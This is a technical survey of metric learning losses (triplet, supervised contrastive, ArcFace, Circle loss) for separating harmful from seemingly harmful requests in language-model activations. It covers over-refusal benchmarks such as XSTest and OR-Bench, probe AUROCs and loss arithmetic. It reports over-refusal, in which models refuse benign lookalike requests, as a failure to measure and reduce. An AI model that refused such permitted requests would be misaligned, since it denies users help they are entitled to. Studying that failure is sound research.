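# Metric learning losses for separating harmful from seemingly harmful requests in a language model's activations

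## What has to be separated, and where in the model?

Metric learning trains a neural network so that the distance between two of its vectors reflects how alike the inputs are. Its best-known use is face recognition, where two photographs of the same person should produce vectors that are close together, and photographs of different people should produce vectors that are far apart. A loss is the quantity that training makes smaller. Researchers have since tried metric learning losses on large language models, to separate requests that a model should refuse from requests that only seem harmful. Most of these experiments use open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

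Safety training teaches a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, but the model also starts refusing harmless requests with similar wording. This side effect, called over-refusal, is why the two kinds of request have to be separated. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing even when "a safe and plausible answer is possible". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned (further trained) three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Refusals of harmful requests and of harmless lookalikes rose together, until the models refused more than a fifth of the lookalikes.

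### Three kinds of request

A request is harmful if fulfilling it would break the developer's policy for the model. A mild example from Lu and colleagues is "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" A seemingly harmful request is benign but shares words or a topic with harmful ones. The standard example is asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

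A request is borderline if its correct label depends on context, intent or policy, so that careful raters may disagree. For example, a shopkeeper might ask which shoplifting methods to look out for. Cui and colleagues, following OpenAI's guidance, count this among the prompts that a model should answer, but a thief could type the same words, and no one could tell the difference from the text.

Pseudo-harmful prompts have no fixed label, according to *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), because developers define harmfulness differently and the user's intention is often impossible to tell from a short prompt. The paper therefore uses three classes. A prompt is harmful if the intention behind it can only be harmful, harmless if the intention is innocent in most cases, and controversial otherwise. Refusing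 a harmless prompt is then a bug, while refusing a controversial one reflects the developer's preference. Read literally, the definition of "harmful" covers very few prompts, because a novelist might ask almost anything for innocent reasons. This makes the controversial class wide.

Human labels support this. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people label prompts to which an automatic classifier gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators who saw the same prompt agreed on whether it was safe or harmful with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The new labels matched those of the original dataset for only 72% of prompts. These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so annotators would disagree less about ordinary traffic. But collections that look purely harmful also contain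 doubtful cases. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts 296 of 390 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse, as clearly harmful. The other 94 are dual-use, objectionable only under a particular policy, or not harmful at all.

Metric learning losses need a label for every example, so they push a borderline request labelled "harmful" away from the benign ones as strongly as any other request with that label, even if a second rater would have disagreed.

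### How researchers measure over-refusal

Experiments usually measure the compliance rate, the share of benign requests that receive a substantive answer. Five collections of prompts recur in these experiments. The oldest is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The others are OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues), PHTest (An and colleagues), OKTest (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*) and CoCoNot (Allen Institute for AI, 2024, *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*). CoCoNot includes a contrast set of benign queries, such as "How to break into the car detailing business?"

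| Benchmark | Benign or disputed prompts | How the prompts came about | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Written by hand, 25 for each of ten types | The authors |
| OKTest | 300, plus 50 held out | GPT-4 wrote questions around a list of sensitive words | The authors, who also corrected grammar |
| CoCoNot (contrast set) | 379 | Hand-made seeds, extended with GPT-4 | Language models and people |
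| OR-Bench | 80,000, with a hard subset of about 1,300 | Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, rewrote harmful requests into benign ones | Majority vote of three language models |
| PHTest | 3,260, of which 1,191 controversial | A search for fluent prompts that three open models would refuse | GPT-4 for fluency, the authors for harmfulness |

XSTest is the smallest and in one respect the most useful, because Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by minimally editing the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A method that relies on vocabulary will fail on such pairs. The ten prompt types include homonyms, figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters.

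The machine-made sets are larger, but their labels are somewhat less reliable. Cui and colleagues compared their three-model vote with expert labels and found that it let through 16% of the harmful prompts. If a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% would be afterwards, though the true starting share was lower. In a set of 80,000, 1.8% is 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Truly harmful prompts would tend to end up in that subset, because it consists of prompts that at least three leading models of 2024 refused. Some of the "over-refusal" measured there may therefore be correct refusal.

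An and colleagues label the controversial prompts in PHTest separately so that evaluators can exclude them. Lu and colleagues treat the whole set as seemingly harmful, which penalizes a model for refusals that An and colleagues regard as legitimate. CoCoNot covers more than safety. Ai2 also wants models to hold back on questions with false premises or missing information, so a benign lookalike in CoCoNot's contrast set need not resemble anything dangerous.

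The older suites have become easy for current models. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports refusal rates of 4.22% for Llama-3-8B and 0.44% for Qwen-2.5-7B. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which ran six models on prompts from ten public suites, describes the classic over-refusal sets as "close to saturated". These sets are still informative about models that researchers have safety-trained themselves, like the three that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned. But a high score on them is weak evidence of how a new commercial model behaves on harder prompts.

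Counting refusals introduces error. Lu and colleagues search replies for stock refusal phrases, a simple method that leaves unclear how to count a reply that declines and then answers anyway. People also find these cases hard. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators failed to agree on about 11% of replies to XSTest prompts. Differences of a point or two in compliance rate therefore deserve little weight. Measurements of harmful compliance are even less reliable. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared two automatic judges and found a correlation of 0.990 between their verdicts on over-refusal, but only 0.356 on harmful compliance in borderline replies.

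### Activations, and why the last token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called an activation. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. The space of all such vectors at one layer is the activation space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out how the vector develops. It starts as a fixed code for the token alone. Each layer then adds two things to it: the output of an attention step, which draws on the activations of that token and all earlier ones, and the output of a small network that works on the single vector. In symbols, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$,

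$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "How can I kill a Python process?", the activation at "kill" is therefore the same, at every layer, as it would be if the sentence went on to name a person. Only activations at later tokens can differ between the two requests, and only the last token's activation can depend on the entire prompt.

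Chat software wraps each message in a template, with markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, so the last token the model reads before replying is usually a marker. Researchers usually read the activation at one of these markers. *COSMIC* (2025) gives two reasons for this choice. The markers carry less of the prompt's own content, and at that point the model is preparing the first token of its reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) instead averages activations over all the markers after the message and over the chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer.

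Lu and colleagues train at a middle layer, partly for engineering convenience. They use layer 13 in two Qwen2.5 models and layer 15 in Llama-3-8B. They argue that training at a very early layer would have too little effect, and that training at a very late one would alter a great many parameters and reduce general ability. They did not try other layers. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, provide some indirect support for this choice. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found that the signal distinguishing attack prompts from benign ones was strongest at intermediate depth and weaker at the last layer. The support is indirect because they measured the trend of the model's uncertainty from token to token, not a distance between activations.

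### Comparing two vectors

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2}, \qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). It ignores length, so it can disagree with distance about which vectors are closest. Let $a=(3,4)$, $b=(6,8)$ and $c=(4,3)$. By distance, $c$ is closer to $a$, at 1.4 compared with 5 for $b$. But $b$ points in the same direction as $a$, so its cosine similarity to $a$ is 1, compared with 0.96 for $c$. Scaling all vectors to length 1 first removes the disagreement, because the distance $d$ then satisfies $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$.

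Arditi and colleagues compare whole classes by averaging the activations of 128 harmful instructions and subtracting the average for 128 harmless ones. The resulting vector gives the direction and distance between the two averages, but not how widely the individual requests are spread. Two averages can lie five units apart while the requests scatter over twenty. The harmless instructions also come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks, so the two groups differ in subject and wording as well as in harm, and seemingly harmful requests would make a much stricter comparison.

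### Telling apart, lying apart, acting differently

"The model separates harmful from harmless requests" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Separation can mean that some classifier can tell the classes apart. The usual choice is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. It has to be tested on new prompts, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can split 450 training points in general position under any labelling, even a random one.

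Probes are commonly evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen benign one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed filter needs one. Suppose four harmful requests score 9, 8, 7 and 6, four benign ones score 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the filter blocks everything above 5. All eight decisions are correct. If an update to the model then raises every score by 5, the harmful requests score 14 to 11 and the benign ones 9 to 6. Every harmful request still scores above every benign one, so AUROC is still 1, but the filter now blocks all eight requests, including the four benign ones. Raising the threshold to 10 would fix this, but someone would have to notice the problem and have labelled examples to set the new threshold.

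Separation can also mean that the classes lie far apart, which is what metric learning trains for. A probe can tell the classes apart even when they are close together. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, where the first is 0.1 for harmful requests and −0.1 for benign ones, and the second encodes the topic and ranges from −10 to 10. A probe that reads the first number makes no mistakes. But a request about killing a person, at (0.1, 10), is 0.2 away from one about killing a Python process, at (−0.1, 10), and 20 away from a harmful request on another topic, at (0.1, −10). Its nearest neighbour is therefore the benign request, by either distance or cosine.

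Finally, it can mean that the model acts on the difference, refusing one kind of request and answering the other. Neither a good probe nor a wide gap guarantees this. An and colleagues describe a Llama 2 model that declined both harmful and seemingly harmful prompts, although it often gave a stock refusal a lower probability for the seemingly harmful ones. Ranking XSTest's prompts by that probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.793, so the probability carried information about the difference that the replies did not reflect. The opposite mismatch, which is more dangerous, also occurs. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals while a linear probe still identifies the harmful requests that the model has begun to answer.

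## How do margin and contrastive losses from face recognition and retrieval work?

An ordinary image classifier has one output for each class in its training data, so it can't check whether a traveller matches a passport photograph if the traveller wasn't in that data. In *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification* (2005), Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun addressed problems like this, where there are very many categories, unknown at training time, with only a few examples of each. They proposed training a network to turn images into vectors, so that the distance between two vectors approximates how different the images are in meaning. A system can then verify an identity by comparing that distance with a threshold, even for people who were not in the training data.

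Later systems used this design at a much larger scale. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a model on 100 to 200 million images of about 8 million people, or 12 to 25 images per person, and tested it on a million images of other people. Image retrieval, finding the images in a collection most like a given one, has the same structure. In one of their tests, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Circle Loss*, trained a model on photographs of 11,318 products and tested it on 11,316 other products, with about five photographs of each. Scagnetto (2026), in *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale*, applied the same approach to the heartbeats of about 20,000 hospital patients, none of whom had contributed to the training data.

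### Pairs

Suppose a language model's activation for one harmful request has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to its activation for another harmful request, and of 0.70 to its activation for a seemingly harmful one. The first request is the anchor, whose position the loss is correcting. The other harmful request is the positive, which should lie near the anchor, and the seemingly harmful request is the negative, which should lie far from it. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the positive is at a Euclidean distance of 0.63 from the anchor and the negative is at 0.77, so the positive is already closer, but only by 0.14.

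Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, trained on pairs. Let $D$ be the distance between two vectors, let $Y$ be 0 if the pair belongs together and 1 if it doesn't, and let $m$ be the margin. The pairwise contrastive loss is

$$L = (1-Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; m-D)^2.$$

A pair that belongs together adds half its squared distance to the loss. A pair that doesn't belong together adds to the loss only if its points are closer than the margin $m$, which is the radius of a sphere around each point. Hadsell and colleagues compare this to two kinds of spring. The first pulls its ends together until they touch, and the second pushes its ends apart until the distance between them is $m$, then exerts no force.

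With a margin of 1, the positive in the example adds 0.20 to the loss and the negative adds 0.025. The force on each is the size of its loss term's derivative with respect to distance, which is $D = 0.63$ for the positive and $m - D = 0.23$ for the negative. The loss therefore pulls the two harmful requests together almost three times as hard as it pushes the lookalike away, even though the goal is to separate the lookalike from harmful requests.

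The pull also continues until the distance reaches zero. Schroff and colleagues objected that such a loss drives all the images of one person towards a single point. Hoffer and Ailon also argued in *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) that whether two things count as similar depends on what else is in the data, which makes a network trained on pairs sensitive to calibration. Two questions about bleach are similar in a collection of everything people ask but may be dissimilar in a collection of questions about cleaning, and the loss has to use the same fixed radius for both.

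The choice of pairs matters at least as much as the formula, because it determines which differences the network learns to ignore. Hadsell and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten 4s and 9s that they had shifted sideways by up to six pixels. When they used only the images with the most similar pixels as positive pairs, the network produced five clusters, one for each position. When they also paired each image with its own shifted copies, the network instead grouped similar characters together regardless of position. For requests, the aim is to choose pairs that teach the network to ignore vocabulary and topic.

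### Triplets and hard negatives

FaceNet's triplet loss drops the fixed radius and compares two distances. For an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ and a negative $n$,

$$L = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \alpha\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the margin. The loss is zero as soon as the negative is farther away than the positive by at least $\alpha$. Using cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, and a margin of 0.25, the example gives $0.20 - 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.15$. Training could bring this to zero by moving the positive to a similarity of 0.85 and the negative to 0.60, or by moving only one of them.

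Interpreting a margin requires knowing which distance it applies to. Schroff and colleagues used squared Euclidean distance and a margin of 0.2. For vectors of length 1, squared Euclidean distance is twice cosine distance, so their margin equals 0.1 in cosine terms. The gap in the example is also 0.1, so with FaceNet's settings this triplet would have zero loss and the network would learn nothing from it.

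Because only the difference between distances counts, the images of one person don't have to map to a single point. They can lie along a curve, for example from left profile to right profile, as long as images of other people are farther away. Schroff and colleagues gave this as their reason for preferring triplets, though they didn't run the comparison. Sun and colleagues consider the same freedom a defect. Suppose one anchor has a similarity of 0.5 to its positive and 0.2 to its negative, and another has similarities of 0.7 and 0.4. Both satisfy a margin of 0.3, but a single threshold for the whole system has to fit between 0.4 and 0.5.

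The number of triplets makes training difficult in practice. Lu and colleagues, who apply a related loss to over-refusal, train on only 250 seemingly harmful and 500 harmful prompts, but even these would yield 93.5 million triplets. Most triplets in a large collection soon satisfy the margin, so their loss is zero and processing them wastes computation. Hard-negative mining looks for the remaining triplets by finding, for each anchor, negatives that the network currently places close by. Searching the whole training set would take too long, so Schroff and colleagues searched within batches of about 1,800 images, chosen to include around 40 images of each person.

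Hard negatives are the part of face recognition that carries over best to refusals. In face recognition, a hard negative is a stranger who looks like the anchor, and a large enough batch of faces will contain one by chance. Seemingly harmful requests are hard negatives that people write on purpose. For example, someone wrote "How do I kill a Python process?" to be benign but resemble a threat.

If the program always picks the negative closest to the anchor, it picks mislabeled images, a well-known danger of mining that Schroff and colleagues also point out. A photograph of the same person under the wrong name is the hardest possible negative, and training on it pushes apart two images that belong together.

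### Collapse

The other danger is that the network maps every input to the same vector. The simplest way to cause this is to train only on pairs that belong together. Hadsell and colleagues note that a constant output then brings the loss to zero.

Triplet training can also collapse, giving every input the same vector. Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.60 to the anchor and the hardest negative has 0.80. The loss is $0.40 - 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45$. After collapse, both distances would be zero and only the margin of 0.25 would remain, so collapse would lower the loss. Schroff and colleagues saw this happen early in training and switched to what they call semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin. The loss for such a triplet is always below the margin, so collapse would raise it. The running example is semi-hard, and collapse would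 raise its loss from 0.15 to 0.25.

Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, proved a related result for losses that depend only on cosine similarity. If all the vectors are identical, or all lie along one line, the gradient is zero, so training does not move them. In a simulation with 50 random points in 50 dimensions, the points spread out with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.1 but fell onto a line with a step size of 1. To prevent this, they fix a prototype vector for each class in advance, with all the prototypes at right angles to one another, and add a loss term that pulls labelled examples towards the prototype of their class.

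If the vectors for all harmful requests pointed one way and those for all benign requests pointed the opposite way, the two classes would be as far apart as possible, but every vector would lie on one line and carry no other information. That is acceptable in face recognition, which needs only identity. A language model still has to answer the benign requests, so its later layers need information about their content. Lu and colleagues therefore add a small second term to their loss that penalises the model for getting worse at predicting text.

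### Many comparisons at once

A triplet uses one positive and one negative. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare each anchor with everything else in the batch. Let $z_i$ be the anchor's vector, scaled to length 1, let $P(i)$ be the set of other examples with the same label, and let $\tau$ be a positive number called the temperature. The loss for the anchor is

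$$L_i = \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{\,z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i} e^{\,z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the positive's share of the anchor's total similarity to the batch, and the loss is small when the positives account for nearly all of that total. With the temperature of 0.1 that Khosla and colleagues used, the loss in the example is $\log(1+e^{-1}) = 0.31$. If the batch contained ten lookalikes at 0.70 instead of one, the loss would be 1.54.

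This loss automatically gives hard negatives more weight, so you don't need to search for them as long as the batch contains some. Each negative exerts a force proportional to its share of the total, and that share grows exponentially with similarity. A negative at similarity 0.70 has $e^5$, or about 148, times the share of a negative at 0.20.

Large batches make it more likely that an anchor's negatives include the examples hardest to distinguish from it. Khosla and colleagues trained with up to 6,144 images at a time and found 2,048 enough for most purposes. Lu and colleagues use batches of 32 prompts, which already take about 80 gigabytes of memory for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. With two equally common labels, a batch of 32 gives each anchor 15 positives and 16 negatives. Those 16 negatives are unlikely to include the one prompt that differs from the anchor by a single word,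 unless someone deliberately puts the two in the same batch.

Positives also appear in the denominator, so the gradient pushes a positive away from the anchor if it already holds more than an equal share among the positives. The loss is therefore lowest when all members of a class are equally close to each other. This suits a class of similar examples, such as photographs of one puppy, better than a varied class such as harmful requests.

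Small changes in such formulas can greatly affect accuracy. When Khosla and colleagues moved the average over positives from outside the logarithm to inside it, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. An ordinary classifier of the same design scored 78.2%.

They also didn't apply the loss directly to the vectors they went on to use. During training, they passed those vectors through a small extra network before computing the loss, and they discarded that network afterwards. Lu and colleagues apply their loss directly to the model's activations at a middle layer, so the layers above can't use any information that the loss removes from those activations.

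### A margin measured as an angle

Pairs, triplets and batches all compare examples with each other. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, went back to the ordinary classifier and changed its last layer. That layer holds one vector per class, which serves as the class's prototype, and it scores an example by multiplying the example's vector with each prototype. If all these vectors have length 1, the score for class $j$ is $\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the example and the prototype. ArcFace adds a margin $m$ to the angle for the correct class $y$ and multiplies all scores by a scale $s$:

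$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{\,s\,[\cos\theta_j-\cos(\theta_y+m)]}\Big).$$

Similarities between requests don't determine their angles to the prototypes, so the example needs those angles too. Suppose the harmful anchor is 40 degrees from the prototype for harmful requests and 50 degrees from the prototype for seemingly harmful ones, and the scale is 10. Without a margin, the loss is $\log(1+e^{10(0.643-0.766)})$, or 0.26. A margin of 0.2 radians adds 11.5 degrees to the anchor's angle to its own prototype, making it 51.5 degrees. The loss then treats the anchor as slightly closer to the wrong prototype, although it is actually 10 degrees closer to the correct one, and rises to 0.80.

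On a sphere of radius 1, an angle in radians is the length of an arc along the surface, so adding the margin to the angle separates classes by a strip of constant width. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the margin from the cosine instead, so the strip's width varies with position. The practical difference is small. In one of Deng and colleagues' comparisons, on frontal and profile photographs of faces, ArcFace reached 95.56% accuracy and CosFace 95.44%.

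For faces, Deng and colleagues used a scale of 64 and a margin of 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees. They did not need to choose triplets, and in their tests a margin between examples and prototypes worked better than a margin within triplets. However, the last layer grows with the number of people in the training data. They discarded that layer after training because its prototypes represent those people, and the test uses different people.

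The margin applies to every example, whether or not its label is right. *Angular Learning* (Wu and Wang, 2019) argues that this forces mislabelled and unusual examples towards the centre of a class where they don't belong, and that the network then generalises worse. Wu and Wang were promoting their own softer loss, but the mechanism they describe follows from the formula.

### Circle loss, in two versions

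In the triplet loss, a step that raises the similarity to the positive by 0.1 is worth exactly as much as a step that lowers the similarity to the negative by 0.1. Sun and colleagues thought this wasteful. If the positive is already at 0.8 and the negative is also at 0.8, nearly all the effort should go into the negative. Circle loss therefore gives each similarity its own weight, which grows with the distance from its ideal value. Writing $s_p$ and $s_n$ for the similarities to a positive and a negative, $m$ for the margin and $\gamma$ for the scale,

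$$L = \log\Big[1+\sum_n e^{\gamma\,\alpha_n (s_n-m)}\;\sum_p e^{-\gamma\,\alpha_p (s_p-(1-m))}\Big].$$

The targets are a similarity above $1-m$ for positives and below $m$ for negatives. Sun and colleagues define the weights as

$$\alpha_p = \max(0,\;1+m-s_p), \qquad \alpha_n = \max(0,\;s_n+m).$$

With one positive and one negative, the boundary between satisfied and unsatisfied pairs is $s_n^2 + (1-s_p)^2 = 2m^2$. The loss gets its name because this boundary is an arc of a circle when the two similarities are plotted against each other. The circle's centre is the ideal outcome, where the positive has similarity 1 and the negative has similarity 0.

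In the same example, with a margin of 0.25 and the scale of 16 that Lu and colleagues chose, the positive at 0.80 meets its target of 0.75, but the negative at 0.70 is far above its target of 0.25. The weights are 0.45 for the positive and 0.95 for the negative. The exponent is $16\,(0.95\times 0.45 - 0.45\times 0.05) = 6.48$, and the loss, $\log(1+e^{6.48})$, is also 6.48 to two decimals.

Lu and colleagues cite this loss but print different weights in their appendix:

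$$\alpha_p = \max(0,\;1-m-s_p), \qquad \alpha_n = \max(0,\;s_n-m).$$

The weight for the positive is now zero, because 0.80 exceeds 0.75, and the weight for the negative is 0.45. The exponent is $16\times 0.45\times 0.45 = 3.24$ and the loss is 3.28.

Comparing the two totals is not very informative, because the formulas have different minimums. With one positive and one negative, Sun and colleagues' version can fall to 0.13, while Lu and colleagues' version can't fall below 0.69 even when both targets are met. The 2020 weights keep pulling the two harmful requests together after they reach the target, with a force that fades as the loss shrinks. The weights in the 2026 appendix stop pulling them together at a similarity of 0.75, an angle of 41 degrees, and stop pushing the lookalike away at 0.25, so the class can stay looser. That may well be an advantage for a class as mixed as harmful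 requests, but Lu and colleagues don't comment on the change or test it.

It is also possible that their program uses the original weights and only the appendix differs. Such mismatches have happened before with these losses. According to a comment in the source code of *ContrastiveLoss*, part of a widely used software library from BAIR at Berkeley, its first implementation of the 2006 pairwise loss used $m - D^2$ where Hadsell and colleagues had $(m-D)^2$. For the negative in the example, the first formula gives 0.40 and the second gives 0.05. Anyone repeating an experiment with "Circle loss" or "contrastive loss" should check the formula in the code as well as the name of the loss.

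The scale also controls how strongly the hardest pairs dominate the loss. Under Sun and colleagues' formula with a scale of 16, a negative at a similarity of 0.70 is pushed away about nine times as hard as one at 0.60. With the scale of 256 they used for faces, the ratio exceeds a hundred trillion, so in practice only the hardest negative in the batch counts. Lu and colleagues chose a low scale, which spreads the loss's effect over more pairs and so limits the damage one wrong label can do.

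Circle loss improved only modestly on earlier losses. It scored 98.50% on a large face identification test, compared with 98.36% for ArcFace, and did slightly worse than a competing loss on a collection of car photographs.

### How far requests resemble faces

Face recognition needed these losses because the people a system has to recognize are not the people in its training data. A safety filter also meets new requests, such as a fraud that nobody had thought of last year, but each request still receives one of the same two labels, and an ordinary classifier already has an output for each label.

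With two classes, ArcFace almost turns into such a classifier. Let $W_h$ and $W_b$ be the prototypes for harmful and seemingly harmful requests and $x$ the activation of a harmful request, all of length 1. Without the margin, the loss is

$$L = \log\big(1+e^{-s\,(W_h-W_b)\cdot x}\big),$$

which is the standard loss for training a linear probe, with $W_h - W_b$ as the probe's weights. There are only two differences from a common probe: the margin, and the fact that the gradient also changes the model underneath. The prototypes are worth keeping after training, since no third class will arrive.

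With two classes, crowding disappears as well. Wang and colleagues derived how large the scale has to be for an example at the centre of its class to reach a given probability. To reach 99%, the scale has to be about 16 with 85,000 identities, as in one of Deng and colleagues' training sets, and 2.3 with two classes. ArcFace's gain over the ordinary loss also seems to shrink when there are few classes. On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing pictures, Wu and Wang measured an error rate of 6.27% for ArcFace and 6.30% for the ordinary loss. In a separate test of training speed, ArcFace had a lower error rate after 20 passes through the data (9.23% against 12.55%), but the two were level after 200 (6.22% against 6.21%). Neither test involved text, so the results are only suggestive for language models.

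The classes also differ from those in face recognition. All photographs of one person have a common cause, that person's face, while harmful requests have only a policy in common. A request for a phishing email and a request for a poison share no words, topic or method, yet every loss that pulls a class together treats them like two pictures of the same person. The seemingly harmful class is odder still, because its prompts are grouped by whether a model might wrongly refuse them. In Lu and colleagues' training set, any two prompts from XSTest's benign half count as positives for each other, so the loss pulls the question about the Python process towards questions about the private details of fictional characters.

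In theory, this favours the triplet loss over the pairwise loss, because only the triplet loss lets a class spread out. It also suggests using finer classes, one for each kind of harm and one for each kind of lookalike. That would bring the problem closer to face recognition, and a developer who discovered a new kind of fraud could store a few examples and compare incoming requests with them, without retraining.

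The comparison with face recognition is weakest on labels. If two annotators disagree about whether two photographs show the same woman, one of them is wrong, and better annotators can settle it. Deng and colleagues did roughly that when they cleaned their training data, using annotators familiar with the ethnic groups in the photographs. Better annotators can't settle the labels when a shopkeeper and a thief type the same question about shoplifting. If the training set contains both copies with opposite labels, their activations are identical, with a cosine similarity of 1, and no amount of training can separate them. The triplet loss for such a pair never falls below the margin, and the Circle loss weight on it is 1.25, the maximum. Hard-negative mining would choose this pair first. The losses therefore weight the pairs with the least reliable labels most heavily, and borderline requests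 supply many more such pairs than a cleaned collection of faces does.

Literature searches found no published use of ArcFace or CosFace to separate harmful from seemingly harmful requests. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a paper could easily describe an angular margin in an appendix under another name. There is therefore no known direct test of the claim that ArcFace should work for refusals because it works for faces.

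The best argument for using metric learning on a language model comes from Lu and colleagues, who want to teach a model to refuse a harmful request without also teaching it to refuse a harmless one that looks similar. They argue that this spillover grows with the similarity between the two requests' activations. The argument needs only two labels and doesn't depend on a resemblance to face recognition. It would hold even if a simple probe could already tell the requests apart.

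## How separate are harmful and seemingly harmful requests before such training?

How accurately a simple probe separates harmful from benign requests depends mostly on which benign requests researchers use. Probes make few mistakes when the benign requests are everyday tasks, which leaves little for a new loss to improve, but they make many more when the benign requests seem harmful.

### Everyday requests are easy to tell from harmful ones

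*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.958 to 0.973 for linear probes trained on harmful and benign prompts, and AUROCs almost as high for models that had never had safety training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were five standard deviations apart in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, so the two groups hardly overlap. The gap is smaller in some models, such as the multilingual model in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), where it did not exceed 0.95 standard deviations at any layer.

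Small samples can make two classes of prompts look more separate than they are. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) plotted activations from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, in two dimensions. With 100 prompts per class, a straight line separated the harmful prompts from everyday ones, but with 5,000 per class the two overlapped. This overlap doesn't contradict the probe results, because probes can use all 4,096 numbers in each activation vector, while a two-dimensional plot discards most of the differences between vectors. Sample size is still a concern, because the main studies of seemingly harmful requests used only 100 or 200 prompts of each kind.

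### The harder comparison

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the separation between harmful and seemingly harmful requests most directly, in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They ran 200 harmful prompts and 200 benign prompts of a kind that models tend to refuse through Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 32-layer model from 2023. At each layer, they scaled the last token's activation to length 1 and trained a linear probe to classify the prompts, using five-fold cross-validation.

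They also measured how far apart the classes lie. Let $\mu_h$ and $\mu_s$ be the average activations for harmful and seemingly harmful prompts, and let $S_h$ and $S_s$ be the average squared distances of the prompts from their own class's average. The separation ratio is

$$R=\frac{\|\mu_h-\mu_s\|^2}{\tfrac12(S_h+S_s)}.$$

| Layer | Probe AUROC | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.052 |
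| 5 | 0.684 | 0.087 |
| 9 | 0.761 | 0.219 |
| 13 | 0.858 | 0.357 |
| 17 | 0.737 | 0.311 |
| 21 | 0.716 | 0.288 |
| 25 | 0.686 | 0.259 |
| 29 | 0.678 | 0.207 |

Even the best of these probes, at layer 13, would make a poor filter. If its scores for harmful requests and lookalikes follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that catches 95% of harmful requests would also block about 55% of lookalikes. With an AUROC of 0.965, typical of the easy comparison, the same kind of threshold would block about 18% of everyday requests.

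The separation ratio matters more for metric learning, which works on distances. If both classes have the same spread $S$, the average squared distance is $2S$ between two prompts from the same class and $2S + RS$ between two prompts from different classes. At layer 13, these values are $2S$ and $2.357S$, so a harmful prompt is only about 18% farther from a lookalike than from another harmful prompt in squared distance, or 9% in ordinary distance. A margin loss would have plenty of room to widen this gap.

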